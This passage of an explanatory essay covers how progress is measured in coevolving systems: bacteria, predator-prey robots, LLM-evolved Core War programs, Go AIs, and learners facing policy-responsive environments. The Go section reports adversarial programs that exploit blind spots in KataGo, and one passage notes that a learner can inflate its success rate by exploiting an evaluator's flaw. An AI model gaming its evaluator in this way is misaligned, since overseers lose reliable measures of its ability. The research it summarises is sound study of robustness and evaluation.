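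Lenski and colleagues argue that these interactions can't explain the long rise in fitness. A mutation that helps a cell only because of its present neighbours should improve its results against those neighbours, but there is no reason it should keep improving the population's results against an ancestor its members have not met for decades. Gains against the ancestor suggest that the bacteria have adapted to the parts of the environment that have stayed the same, for example by using glucose more quickly.

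This argument would be undermined if the competition were intransitive, as in rock, paper, scissors. Earlier researchers had tested for intransitivity in hundreds of competitions among 21 samples from one population and found no significant sign of it. The 2015 data were consistent with that result, since fitness measured against the opponent from generation 40,000 matched the prediction from the earlier competitions with the ancestor, with four populations somewhat above it and five below.

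Even when the opponent doesn't change, which of two populations counts as fitter can depend on how fitness is measured. Suppose that one population doubles 8 times in a day's competition while the ancestor doubles 5 times. A second population, in its own competition with the ancestor, uses up the food sooner, so it doubles only 7 times and the ancestor 4.2 times. The second population is fitter by Lenski's ratio of doublings (1.67 against 1.6), but the first is fitter by the difference in doublings per day (3 against 2.8).

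Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, show that the choice of fitness measure could in principle create a false trend. In their simulated example, bacteria gradually turn less of their food into new cells, and their fitness keeps rising when measured by the ratio after it has stopped rising when measured per day. When they recalculated the results of the real experiment, the long-term rise in fitness since 1988 was the same by both measures. But the two measures disagreed about the ranking of the twelve populations at almost every date, and about which was the fittest overall.

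The test against the ancestor no longer works for some populations. The medium has always contained citrate, a chemical that the ancestor can't eat under these conditions. Only one population has evolved the ability to eat it. Its success in a competition now depends so strongly on how many cells there are, and on how many of them eat citrate, that the standard test no longer gives a meaningful measure of fitness. Lenski and his co-authors left it out of the average, along with two populations that no longer form colonies they can count reliably.

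## Computer programs evolved to beat earlier programs

Programmers who evolve competing programs can save an exact copy of every program, as microbiologists freeze bacteria, and run contests between any two generations as often as they like. Like the microbiologists, they need these contests because results against current opponents don't show whether a program is improving. A rising win rate may only mean that the program's opponents have become worse.

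### Past, future and unrelated opponents

In *Tracking the Red Queen* (1995), Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a test much like a time-shift experiment. The researcher saves the best individual of every generation and tests it against the best opponents of all earlier generations. If its results rise and fall as the opponents get older, the two sides have probably been cycling through the same strategies.

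A program can beat every earlier opponent without being good in general. For example, it could store a winning reply to each of a thousand past opponents and lose to the next one. Researchers therefore distinguish **local progress** (against current opponents), **historical progress** (against opponents from earlier generations) and **global progress** (against all possible opponents).

No test can cover every possible opponent, but some come closer than others. If robots from generation 50,000 do better against the final generation of opponents than robots from generation 10,000 do, the later robots have gained something useful against opponents from outside their own generation. Opponents from a separate run provide a more independent test because they share no history with the robots. Programs written by people can also serve as an external benchmark.

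In an experiment published in 1998, Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano tested evolving robots against a "hall of fame", an archive of the best opponents from every earlier generation. The robots became better at beating the archived opponents, but they were less effective overall than robots evolved without the archive.

### What the plain method lacked

In *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, Simione and Nolfi (2019) evolved simulated predator and prey robots for 150,000 generations. The prey's score was the fraction of the available time it survived, and the predator's score was the remaining fraction. They compared three methods and ran each five times.

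The main method kept 80 predators and 80 prey. It picked ten of one kind and evolved copies of them for 100 generations against ten of the other kind, which stayed fixed. It then tested the resulting robots against all 80 opponents and kept the best 80 of the 90 robots of that kind. A change that helped against the ten but did more harm against the other 70 therefore tended to disappear.

The plain method tested every robot against all 80 opponents in every generation and held none back. It produced no historical progress, and no global progress apart from one positive result among many comparisons, which could easily be chance. A shortage of opponents doesn't explain this lack of progress, because each robot faced more opponents at a time than under the main method.

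Under the main method, both kinds of robot improved:

| Robots from generation 150,000 | Score against opponents of their own generation | Score against opponents from generation 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Predators | about 0.25 | about 0.6 |
| Prey | about 0.75 | about 0.9 |

The predators improved over the course of the experiment, but their score against their contemporaries fell because the prey improved more. Judged by that score alone, the predators would have seemed to be getting worse.

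The gains also held against opponents the robots had never met. Predators from generation 80,000 did significantly better against the final prey than predators from generation 30,000, and prey from generation 120,000 did better against the final predators than prey from generation 70,000. Simione and Nolfi found no further significant gains after generation 80,000 for predators or generation 120,000 for prey, but with only five runs, they could have missed small ones.

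The third method kept the held-back opponents but chose the ten training opponents only for strength, while the main method also chose them for variety. It too produced lasting progress, although its final robots did worse against those of the main method. The held-back opponents therefore seem to matter most, and variety among the training opponents adds to the effect.

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) compared four methods in ten runs each, using a newer evolutionary algorithm. Three used archives of past opponents, and the fourth was a version of the method with held-back opponents. All four produced global progress in the long run, so archives don't always lead to the disappointing results of 1998. But with the archive methods the robots sometimes got worse, and only the fourth method produced steady improvement. Its best predators averaged 0.57 against the best prey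 from all the methods, compared with 0.28 for predators from the simplest archive method. The study did not include the plain method, so it doesn't show how much an archive alone helps.

Even the best robots had odd weaknesses. One generally effective predator spun harmlessly on the spot whenever a particular prey moved back and forth in front of it.

### Digital Red Queen

**Core War** is a programming game from 1984 in which programs called warriors run in the same simulated computer, and the last one running wins. The memory is a ring of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. The computer executes one instruction from each warrior in turn. Warriors can write anywhere in the memory, including over each other's code. A process that reaches an instruction called DAT stops, and a warrior with no running processes is eliminated. Some warriors scatter DAT instructions through the memory,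 some copy themselves to many places, and some search for an opponent's code before attacking.

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to write and modify warriors. Their program scored each new version in simulated battles. In a battle of N warriors, N points accrue evenly over time, and the warriors still running at each moment split the points for that moment. For example, in a duel, a warrior that eliminates its opponent halfway through scores 1.5 and the opponent scores 0.5.

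The search sorted warriors by how many processes they started and how much of the memory they used, and kept the best one of each type rather than only the highest scorer overall. A mediocre warrior of an unusual type could therefore survive and lead to a better one. When Kumar and colleagues removed this sorting, the search produced weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

They first evolved warriors against fixed opponents. For each of 294 human-written warriors, they ran 1,000 steps of evolution to find a warrior that could beat it. Without evolution, a single warrior from the language model defeated only 1.7% of the human-written warriors on average. After evolution, 96.3% of the human-written warriors lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior, but the average evolved warrior defeated or tied only 27.9% of them.

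The higher figure is less impressive than it looks because the collection contained a specialist for each of the 294 opponents. A player using the collection would have to know the opponent before choosing a warrior.

In the second experiment, the target changed. Kumar and colleagues began 96 runs, each from a different human warrior. In the first round of a run, the search evolved a warrior to beat the human one. In the second round, it evolved another to beat both, and so on. The researchers varied the memory, which is the number of past winners that a new warrior had to face, from one to ten. Past winners never changed after their round. Since warriors can in principle carry out any computation, a new winner can use a strategy that no earlier one used, as in an innovating environment.

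To measure progress, the researchers had each winner fight duels against 317 warriors written by humans. They call the share that a winner defeated or tied its **generality**. On average, generality rose over the rounds, whatever the length of the memory. The runs started from different warriors and never exchanged any, so this is good evidence that the increase was not an accident of one contest. One of the better evolved warriors defeated or tied 84.5% of the human-written ones.

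Winners from different runs also became more alike in behaviour, which Kumar and colleagues define as a warrior's list of scores against the human warriors. But the variation in the winners' code between runs stayed about the same, as measured with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. The researchers liken this to the eyes of insects and mammals, which evolved independently and do similar jobs in different ways.

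When the search remembered ten earlier winners instead of one, there were 77% fewer three-way cycles among the winners, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If every winner could beat each of its predecessors in a duel, there would be no such cycles, because the newest of any three would beat the other two. Some cycles remained partly because the search scored each new warrior in one battle against all the remembered winners at once, rather than in separate duels.

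### How strong the convergence is

Over the rounds, each winner in a run behaved more like the previous winner, and behaviour became more similar between runs.

The first result is partly a consequence of the design. Because each new warrior has to face every earlier winner, the latest winner is a tenth of the opposition when there are ten opponents, and would be only a hundredth if there were a hundred. Each added opponent therefore changes the task less, and the responding environment comes to resemble a fixed one. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this. In nature, old opponents die out or keep evolving, so a species' task need not become more stable with time.

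The design doesn't so easily explain why separate runs became alike, which Kumar and colleagues call largely unexpected. They suggest that a single general-purpose behaviour attracts all the runs. But their definition of behaviour probably accounts for some of the similarity. Two warriors that each defeat 30% of the human warriors may defeat completely different ones, while two that each defeat 80% must have at least 60% in common. So as warriors become more general, their lists of scores tend to become more similar, even if they win in different ways. All the runs also used the same language model, which may favour certain designs, although in that case one might expect the code to become more similar too.

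The trend is also weak. It does not appear in every run, and the researchers could detect it only by combining many runs. They fitted a logarithmic curve to it, which means that each doubling of the number of rounds reduces the differences by the same amount. If the differences started at 1 and fell by 0.1 with each doubling, they would reach zero after ten doublings, or 1,024 rounds. If they fell by 0.05, it would take 20 doublings, or about a million rounds. The number of rounds needed for full convergence thus grows exponentially as the trend gets weaker, and nobody knows whether the curve would hold that long.

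The experiment gives good evidence of progress against a fixed standard, weak evidence that the warriors' scores converge, and no evidence that the search approaches a single best program.

### Go programs that lost to weak opponents

Research on the board game Go had already shown that an excellent record can hide a serious weakness. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, and the second program eventually won more than 97% of their games.

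According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacking program wins by building a group of stones, letting KataGo surround it, and then surrounding KataGo's stones in turn. KataGo has many chances to save its ring of stones but doesn't respond to the threat until it is too late. One of the researchers learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman Go programs without a computer's help.

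The attacking program was otherwise a poor player. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that human amateurs beat it easily. KataGo beats the amateurs, the amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, so results can be intransitive even in Go, a game with long-established rankings.

In a two-player zero-sum game such as Go, a program that played a Nash equilibrium strategy and took each colour equally often would win at least half its games against any opponent. KataGo's losses show that it was still far from equilibrium after training by self-play, although its results against ordinary players didn't reveal this.

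In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began to repair the weakness by starting about one in a thousand training games from positions in which the trick was under way. The new networks (the trained part of the program) learned to beat the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against these networks and tried two further repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

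For the first of these, they ran nine rounds of training, each time training KataGo against the latest attacker and then the attacker against the improved KataGo. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. New attackers beat every version. In the results below, "visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move, and 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

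| Version of KataGo | New attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official network, December 2023 | KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Official network, December 2023 | Ring of stones, new variant | 4,096 | 65% |
| Official network, May 2024 | Ring of stones, larger variant | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of repair | Ring of stones, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
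| After nine rounds of repair | Ring of stones, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

The nine-round version would have passed Cliff and Miller's test, because with a moderate amount of search it usually beat every earlier attacker in the series. The attackers also beat earlier versions of KataGo. Both sides had made historical progress, but the separately trained attacker, which had never played the intermediate versions, learned to beat the final version using less than 5% of the defender's computing power.

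The repairs helped somewhat. At high search settings, the repaired version was harder to exploit than the original, and attackers generally won less often when KataGo searched more. *Beyond the Board*, the research group's own summary, reports that the new variant in the second row won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

Human players see the variants of the ring as much the same, and an amateur who understands one can defend against the others. KataGo seems to learn them separately. KataGo's developer explained in a comment on a forum version of *Beyond the Board* that the number of possible variants grows combinatorially, because rings can differ in several ways at once. If ten features of the position could each take two forms, there would be 1,024 variants. An attacker needs only one that works and gains little by looking for more, so each round of repair covers only a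 small part of the possible variants.

The transformer also lost to ring attacks, so convolutional networks can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues think the likely remaining cause is self-play. A program that always faces an opponent with the same blind spot isn't trained to correct it. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it by training a program another way.

The newest KataGo network in their tests dates from May 2024. Later networks may have closed the gap, but showing that would require training new attackers against them, because the old attackers would be an inadequate test.

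### The case for open-ended coevolution

Some researchers draw the opposite lesson from contests like these, that learners need an environment that keeps changing as they improve. Li, Jin and colleagues argue in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) that a fixed set of training examples suits a learner only for a while. If the examples are too hard, training becomes unstable or fails. As the learner improves, the examples become too easy and it stops learning from them. An environment that adjusts its tasks to the learner's current ability can keep those tasks useful for longer.

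Zong and colleagues extend the argument in three steps. First, an AI agent trains against or alongside other agents that are also learning. AlphaStar, which played the strategy game *StarCraft II*, trained against past versions of itself and against "exploiters", agents trained only to find its weaknesses. Next, the tasks, rewards or surroundings change too. In POET, for example, obstacle courses evolve together with the agents that must cross them. Finally, the system revises the rules by which it evolves, including how it measures success. Zong and colleagues see this last step as a route to **open-ended** evolution, which keeps producing meaningful novelty.

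The argument for adapting the tasks is plausible, and the predator and prey robots show that improving opponents can lead to lasting progress. Random opponents would also be new each time, but they never become stronger, so robots that train against them don't learn to beat strong ones.

There is much less evidence for progress without limit. Zong and colleagues compared results across published studies and found that the first two steps improved performance in most settings, but that the gains became smaller and approached a plateau. Small gains can continue for a long time, as they did in the fitness of Lenski's bacteria, so these results don't establish whether progress has a limit. The share of successes may also be too high, because researchers are more likely to publish systems that improved.

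Zong and colleagues hope that the third step will lead beyond the plateau, but they have few examples of it. Most of the systems they discuss change the rules for a single agent, with no coevolving partners, but one, RQGM, evolves agents together with the evaluators that judge them. Under the paper's formal definition, a system is open-ended only if its ability to adapt grows beyond any finite bound, which no finite experiment could confirm.

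An environment that adjusts to the learner also makes progress harder to detect. Suppose a task generator always aims for tasks that the learner solves half the time. The success rate stays near 50% whether the learner improves and the tasks get harder or the learner gets worse and the tasks get easier. The success rate can even rise just because the learner has found a way to exploit a flaw in the evaluator. Zong and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents on fixed benchmarks, against earlier versions of their partners, and with evaluators not used in their training.

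## An environment that responds to the agent's policy

A learner can misjudge her own results even against an opponent who never learns anything. Suppose Ann plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma with Bob, who uses tit-for-tat, so he cooperates in the first round and then copies her last move. Her payoffs in each round are:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3 | 0 |
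| Ann defects | 5 | 1 |

If Ann defects for 100 rounds, she earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. Regret measures how much more she could have earned against the moves Bob actually made. He cooperated once and defected 99 times, so constant cooperation would have earned her only 3, and her regret is zero. But if she had cooperated throughout, Bob would have too, and she would have earned 300.

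If she cooperates throughout, her regret is 200, because constant defection would have earned 500 against Bob's hundred cooperative moves. She can't keep her regret low and also earn close to 3 a round. With Bob's moves held fixed, each time she cooperates she earns 2 less than by defecting if Bob cooperated, and 1 less if he defected, so her regret is at least the number of times she cooperates. To bring her regret per round near zero, she has to defect almost always. Bob then does the same, and she earns about 1 a round.

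### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose a measure that allows for the other side's response, called **policy regret**:

policy regret = the most that any constant action would have earned, with the other side responding to it − what the player earned

Policy regret is 300 − 104 = 196 for constant defection and zero for constant cooperation. If the other side ignores the player's moves, policy regret and ordinary regret are the same.

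Ann can keep her policy regret low by repeating each action for a while before she judges it. Suppose she chooses once every ten rounds and looks only at her average over those ten:

| | After ten rounds of cooperation | After ten rounds of defection |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate for ten rounds | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Defect for ten rounds | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Cooperation now does better in both columns, as it would with any batch of three or more rounds. An ordinary learning rule that treats each batch as a single round will therefore learn to cooperate.

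Arora and his co-authors prove that batches work against any opponent whose response depends only on the player's last m moves, provided that each batch is longer than m. Ann doesn't need to know m, because the recommended batch length grows with the length of the game. With two actions and a million rounds, each batch lasts about 47 rounds. Batching slows learning. With a standard learning rule for players who see only their own payoffs, cutting regret per round to a tenth takes about 100 times as many rounds for ordinary regret and about 1,000 times as many for policy regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) cites a later proof that no method can improve on this rate in general.

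If the opponent's memory is unlimited, no method can keep policy regret low in every case. Suppose Ann chooses one of two doors each day, and an opponent who knows her method fines her every day after the first if she started with the door she was more likely to take. She starts with that door with a probability of at least one half, so she expects to pay at least half of all the possible fines. Always choosing the other door would have cost nothing. Her ordinary regret is still zero, because her choices after the first day don't affect the fines.

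Low policy regret doesn't guarantee a good strategy either, because it is measured only against constant actions. With the slot machine that pays well after a rest, a gambler who always plays the other machine has no policy regret, although alternating between the two would earn her 30% more.

Low policy regret also doesn't guarantee a good outcome when both players are learning. The 2018 paper proves that both kinds of regret can be low if the players use **stable** learning rules, meaning that a change in the opponent's last few moves hardly changes what the rule does next. Multiplicative weights is stable, but tit-for-tat is not, since one move can reverse its response. Yet two players who use multiplicative weights in the prisoner's dilemma both end up defecting and earn about 1 a round. Their policy regret is low because neither could have done better by cooperating, as the other would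 still have learned to defect.

### Death in Damascus

Bob responds to moves Ann has already made, but some environments respond to what a person is likely to do before he does it. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) illustrates this with a story about a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. According to *Death in Damascus*, a page of notes on the passage, the story is certainly much older than the version in Somerset Maugham's play *Sheppey*.

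Gibbard and Harper then suppose the man knows that Death fills in an appointment book weeks ahead, using very reliable predictions, and that a person dies only if the book names the city he is in. If the man decides on Aleppo, his decision is strong evidence that the book names Aleppo, so Damascus looks safer. If he switches to Damascus, that is strong evidence that the book names Damascus, so Aleppo looks safer.

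This is awkward for **causal decision theory**, which evaluates an act by what it causes (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). Nothing the man does now can change the book, so under the theory he should avoid whichever city it probably names. As soon as he decides to do so, the recommendation reverses. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* argues that this instability is no difficulty for the theory, drawing on Brian Skyrms's account of deliberation, in which a person's estimates change as his inclinations do.

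The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a test for such decisions, which *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms, 1990) describes as an equilibrium concept for a single decision-maker. A person's **policy** is the set of probabilities with which he chooses each action. A policy is **ratifiable** if, once he has adopted it and the world has responded, no action would do better than the ones it uses. Neither going to Aleppo for certain nor staying in Damascus for certain is ratifiable. If Death can predict the man's probabilities but not the result of a coin toss, tossing a fair coin is ratifiable, because both cities are equally dangerous. Like a stable prediction model, a ratifiable policy need not be the best one.

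### Learning where to go

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied what happens when rewards depend on the policy and the learner keeps an average reward for each action, as the gambler with two slot machines did. In one of their examples, a company with self-driving cars tests careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so they treat the cars the same way on both, and careful driving probably does better because it prevents accidents. But once other drivers know that all the company's cars are careful, they start cutting in front of them. Journeys then take longer, and some of the safety benefit is lost.

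One of their test problems is a version of Death in Damascus with scores. The traveller gets 10 if he avoids Death, 0 if Death finds him in Damascus, and 5 if Death finds him in Aleppo. Death goes to each city with the same probability as the traveller. If p is the probability of Aleppo, the average scores are

Aleppo: 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p
Damascus: 10p

| Probability of Aleppo | Score in Aleppo | Score in Damascus | Average score of the policy |
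|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 1 | 1.85 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 6.25 |
| 2/3 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 0.9 | 5.5 | 9 | 5.85 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Aleppo is the better choice when p is below two thirds, and Damascus is better when p is above two thirds. Going to Aleppo two thirds of the time is therefore the only ratifiable policy, and in this case it is also the best one.

Now suppose a program faces this choice thousands of times. Under a common rule called **ε-greedy**, it usually picks the city with the higher average score and tries the other, say, 10% of the time, so p can only be 0.9 or 0.1. At 0.9, trips to Damascus score 9 and trips to Aleppo score 5.5, so the average for Damascus rises until it overtakes the one for Aleppo. The program then switches to p = 0.1, where Damascus scores only 1, and the average for Damascus soon falls behind again. The program keeps switching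 and never uses p = 2/3, which would score 6.67 a trip. If it averages over all its past trips, it ends up favouring Aleppo about 92% of the time and scores about 5.5 a trip.

In the original problem, where Death is equally bad in both cities, the same program goes to each city half the time in the long run, as the best policy does. But it scores only 1.8 a trip instead of 5, because Death responds to the program's current policy, not its long-run average.

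A rule called **softmax** can do better because it changes the probabilities gradually. It makes each action's probability proportional to e^(average / temperature), where the temperature is a number the programmer lowers over time. At a temperature of 1, the program would settle on choosing Aleppo about 63% of the time. At 0.1, it would settle at about 66%, and this share approaches two thirds as the temperature falls towards zero.

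In simulations, Bell and his co-authors found that softmax reliably reached this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough. The success rate had a kink where the temperature fell as 1/√n, where n is the number of trips. They don't explain the kink, but the random error in an average also shrinks as 1/√n. If the temperature falls faster than that, a little luck can push the probabilities close to 0 or 1.

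The general result is that learners of this kind can converge only to ratifiable policies. Two conditions apply. The learner must eventually pick the best-looking action almost every time, and its averages must become accurate if its policy settles. Suppose it settled on a policy that was not ratifiable. Some other action would then earn more, its averages would come to reflect this, and it would change its policy. (A learner that stops exploring can escape this, because it no longer has accurate averages for actions it doesn't take.)

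If rewards change continuously with the policy, a ratifiable policy always exists, for much the same reason that a correct price forecast does. But learners may be unable to reach it. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem in which the only ratifiable policy chooses each action with equal probability, and a softmax learner moves away from that policy whenever it gets close.

### When the best policy isn't ratifiable

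In **Newcomb's problem**, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, a player can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box that contains a smaller sum. A predictor has put money in the closed box only if he expected the player to leave the open one. In the version used by Bell and colleagues, the open box contains 5, and the closed box contains 10 with a probability equal to the player's own probability, p, of taking it alone. The average payoffs are

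closed box alone: 10p
both boxes: 10p + 5

Taking both boxes earns 5 more whatever p is, so the only ratifiable policy is to always take both, which earns 5. Always taking only the closed box would earn 10. If a learner that keeps an average payoff for each action converges, it ends up with the worse policy, even though its averages are correct. They measure what each action earns under the current policy, but they leave out the larger effect of changing the policy.

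The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure if Bob cooperates with the same probability p as Ann, instead of copying her last move. Defecting then earns her 1 + p more than cooperating, but a policy of always cooperating earns her 3 and a policy of always defecting earns her 1.

The outcome depends on what the predictor responds to. If he predicts each act correctly 90% of the time, whatever the player's policy, taking only the closed box earns 9 on average and taking both earns 6, so the same learner will now leave the open box. Bell and colleagues think the version in which he responds to the policy is more realistic for AI, since someone with a program's source code may be able to work out its probabilities but not its next random choice.

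Failing to converge can even be an advantage. Suppose a program plays rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who always uses the same probabilities as the program. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. If the program always plays rock, so does the opponent, and every round is a draw. No policy averages more than 0, but always playing rock isn't ratifiable because paper would beat the opponent's rock. The only ratifiable policy is to play each move with equal probability, which averages −3 a round, less than any other policy.

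In the simulations, the learners did not settle on it. They favoured one move, then the move that beats it, and stayed with each new favourite for longer. Bell and colleagues conjecture that the learners never converge, but could not prove it. The replicator equation supports this, since its solutions spiral outward for these payoffs. A learner that plays its favourite move 99% of the time mostly draws and loses only about 0.09 a round, so it does far better by cycling than by converging.

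A learner could instead keep an average for each policy. Bell and his co-authors cite earlier work in which such learners generally end up with the best policy among those they consider. Ann's batches are a simple case, in which the only policies are constant actions. This approach becomes difficult when there are many policies. A traveller who chooses between two cities, with probabilities in steps of 0.1, has 11 policies to compare. If he faces that choice in ten different situations, he has about 26 billion.

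### Preparing for the worst case

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small program that compares whole policies. It uses **infra-Bayesianism**, a theory of learning for cases in which the true environment may not be among the learner's hypotheses. Unlike a Bayesian learner, an infra-Bayesian one can leave some hypotheses without probabilities, and it picks the policy whose lowest expected reward across those hypotheses is highest. For example, it could represent that a machine pays out between 30% and 70% of the time without assigning probabilities to the rates in that range.

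The researchers tested the program on Newcomb's problem with 1 in the open box and 10 in the closed one. It took only the closed box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy. At 55%, leaving the open box raises the chance of finding 10 in the closed one from 45% to 55%, which is worth 1, the same as the open box. However, the researchers had given the program the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Any program that compared policies using this information would have made the same choice.

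In another test, one machine's payout rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70% and the other's from 40% to 80%, and the rates could change every round. The program always chose the second machine, whose rate was never below 40%. It would have kept doing so even if the first machine had paid more for a thousand rounds, because an adversary could have been setting the rates to mislead it. A Bayesian who considered all permitted rates equally likely would also have chosen the second machine.

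The program did learn in a third test. One machine paid 1 in 70% of pulls and the other in 30%, and the learner had to find out which was which. In "risky" worlds, the machine that paid more often also had a small chance of costing 1,000. (The reported losses imply a chance of about 1% per pull and 100 pulls per run.) The researchers compared the program with Bayesian learners that always chose the machine with the higher expected reward:

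| Worlds that were risky | Learner | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expected 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expected 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian who expected 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Planning for the worst case protected the program from a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, however, it led to a high regret of 39.6, equal to that of pulling the worse machine 99 times. A Bayesian with an accurate prior had the same or lower regret in both settings.

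We can learn little from these results about learning in a world that responds to the learner's policy. The machines in the third test don't respond to the program's policy, and in Newcomb's problem the program didn't have to learn how the predictor would respond. Aryal and colleagues also acknowledge that the program's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so its regret per round doesn't approach zero.

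### Mistakes that can't be undone

A learner who has pulled a dangerous machine can stop pulling it, but some mistakes are permanent. Suppose Bob gives up tit-for-tat and instead cooperates until Ann defects once, then defects forever. Ann still earns 3 a round if she always cooperates, but after a single defection she can never again average more than 1.

Ann could avoid defecting if she knew this. But suppose Bob might instead always cooperate, in which case constant defection would earn her 5 a round. The two Bobs behave identically until she defects. If she defects, she may be left with 1 a round when she could have had 3. If she never does, she may be earning 3 when she could have had 5. So no strategy is certain to achieve the best long-run average against both.

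Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, identify conditions that rule this out. They call an environment **recoverable** if the agent can still attain the best long-run average after any finite sequence of actions. The unforgiving Bob is not recoverable, but tit-for-tat is, because even after a million defections Ann needs only one round of cooperation, which earns her 0, before Bob cooperates again.

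Suppose a learner has a possibly infinite list of recoverable environments that includes the true one. Ryabko and Hutter prove that a single policy can, whichever environment is true, bring her average reward as close as she likes to the best achievable average, again and again. Between those times, her average may fall far below the best.

For example, suppose button A always gives a reward of 1. Button B gives 0, but in some worlds it switches to giving 2 forever once the player has pressed it more times in a row than she has pressed A in total. The switch happens only if she has pressed A at least s times, and she doesn't know s. After 1,000 presses of A, she needs 1,001 presses of B to test for the switch. If the test fails, her average reward has dropped from 1 to about 0.5, and she has learned only that s is more than 1,000. To test again, she has to press A more times and then try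 a longer run of B. If B never switches, testing forever repeatedly lowers her average to a half or less. If she stops testing, she misses the higher reward in worlds where s is larger than the values she has tested.

She can recover from every failed test, but not quickly enough. Ryabko and Hutter therefore add a condition on speed. In a **value-stable** environment, the reward lost in recovering from k bad moves becomes negligible compared with k as k grows, as it would if it were proportional to √k. If every environment on the list is value-stable, some policy achieves the best long-run average reward in all of them. Roughly, the learner acts on a hypothesis that fits her experience and occasionally tests another under which she could earn more. If she doesn't get the extra reward, she drops that hypothesis. Because she loses little reward in recovering, the tests have almost no effect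 on her long-run average.

Many familiar cases are value-stable, including any Markov decision process with finitely many situations in which the learner can always get back to each of them. The list can include every value-stable environment that a computer could simulate. But the theorem gives no limit on how long learning takes, and it covers only environments that respond to what the learner has done. It covers Death if he predicts a traveller's destination from past trips, but not if he can read the traveller's policy directly.

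For environments with permanent mistakes, Ryabko and Hutter offer a weaker standard: the best average a player can still be sure of reaching after any history, however bad. This is 5 a round against the Bob who always cooperates, but only 1 against the unforgiving Bob, because the history might already include a defection. Ann can meet this standard against both by defecting from the first round on, but if Bob is the unforgiving one, she forever gives up the extra 2 a round she could have earned by cooperating.

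## What the pragmatist arguments for convergence can still claim

Ryabko and Hutter state what an environment must be like for their learner to succeed in it. Philosophers have made broader claims for trial and error. Charles Sanders Peirce founded pragmatism, the American school that judges ideas by the practical difference they make, and he argued that inquiry eventually leads everyone to the same opinion. Hans Reichenbach and Gerhard Schurz come from another tradition, but their arguments are also pragmatic because they defend a method as the best available means to an end, without proving that it will succeed.

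### Peirce's external permanency

In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), Peirce compared four ways of settling doubts and thought that three of them could not last. Some people cling to whatever they already believe, some states impose a doctrine and punish dissent, and philosophers often adopt whatever seems agreeable to reason. Peirce thought these methods fail because people eventually notice that others believe something different, and that only an accident of upbringing or taste separates them. In metaphysics, he wrote, opinion had swung like a pendulum between material and spiritual theories since the earliest times.

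The fourth way is science, which makes beliefs depend on "some external permanency", which our thinking cannot affect. If real things are independent of our opinions and act on our senses by regular laws, then anyone with enough experience who reasons enough about it will reach the same conclusion.

Peirce, in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), used the speed of light as an example of convergence. One investigator works it out from the transits of Venus, another from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others with laboratory apparatus. Their first results may disagree, but as each improves his method, the results approach a single value. Peirce defined truth as the opinion that all investigators would finally agree on. He set no deadline for this agreement and accepted that perversity could delay it for as long as the human race lasts.

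The results converge for the same reason that a gambler's average approaches a slot machine's true payout rate. Everyone is measuring the same thing, and measuring doesn't change it. The argument therefore applies only to questions whose answers don't depend on what people believe the answers to be.

This is less restrictive than it sounds. Peirce pointed out that although a dream depends on the dreamer's mind, what she dreamt doesn't depend on what anyone later thinks she dreamt. Similarly, an economist can be right or wrong about what a farmer expects, even though the expectation is only a thought. People studying a farm market could eventually agree on last year's price, what the farmers had expected, and the rule that connects the two.

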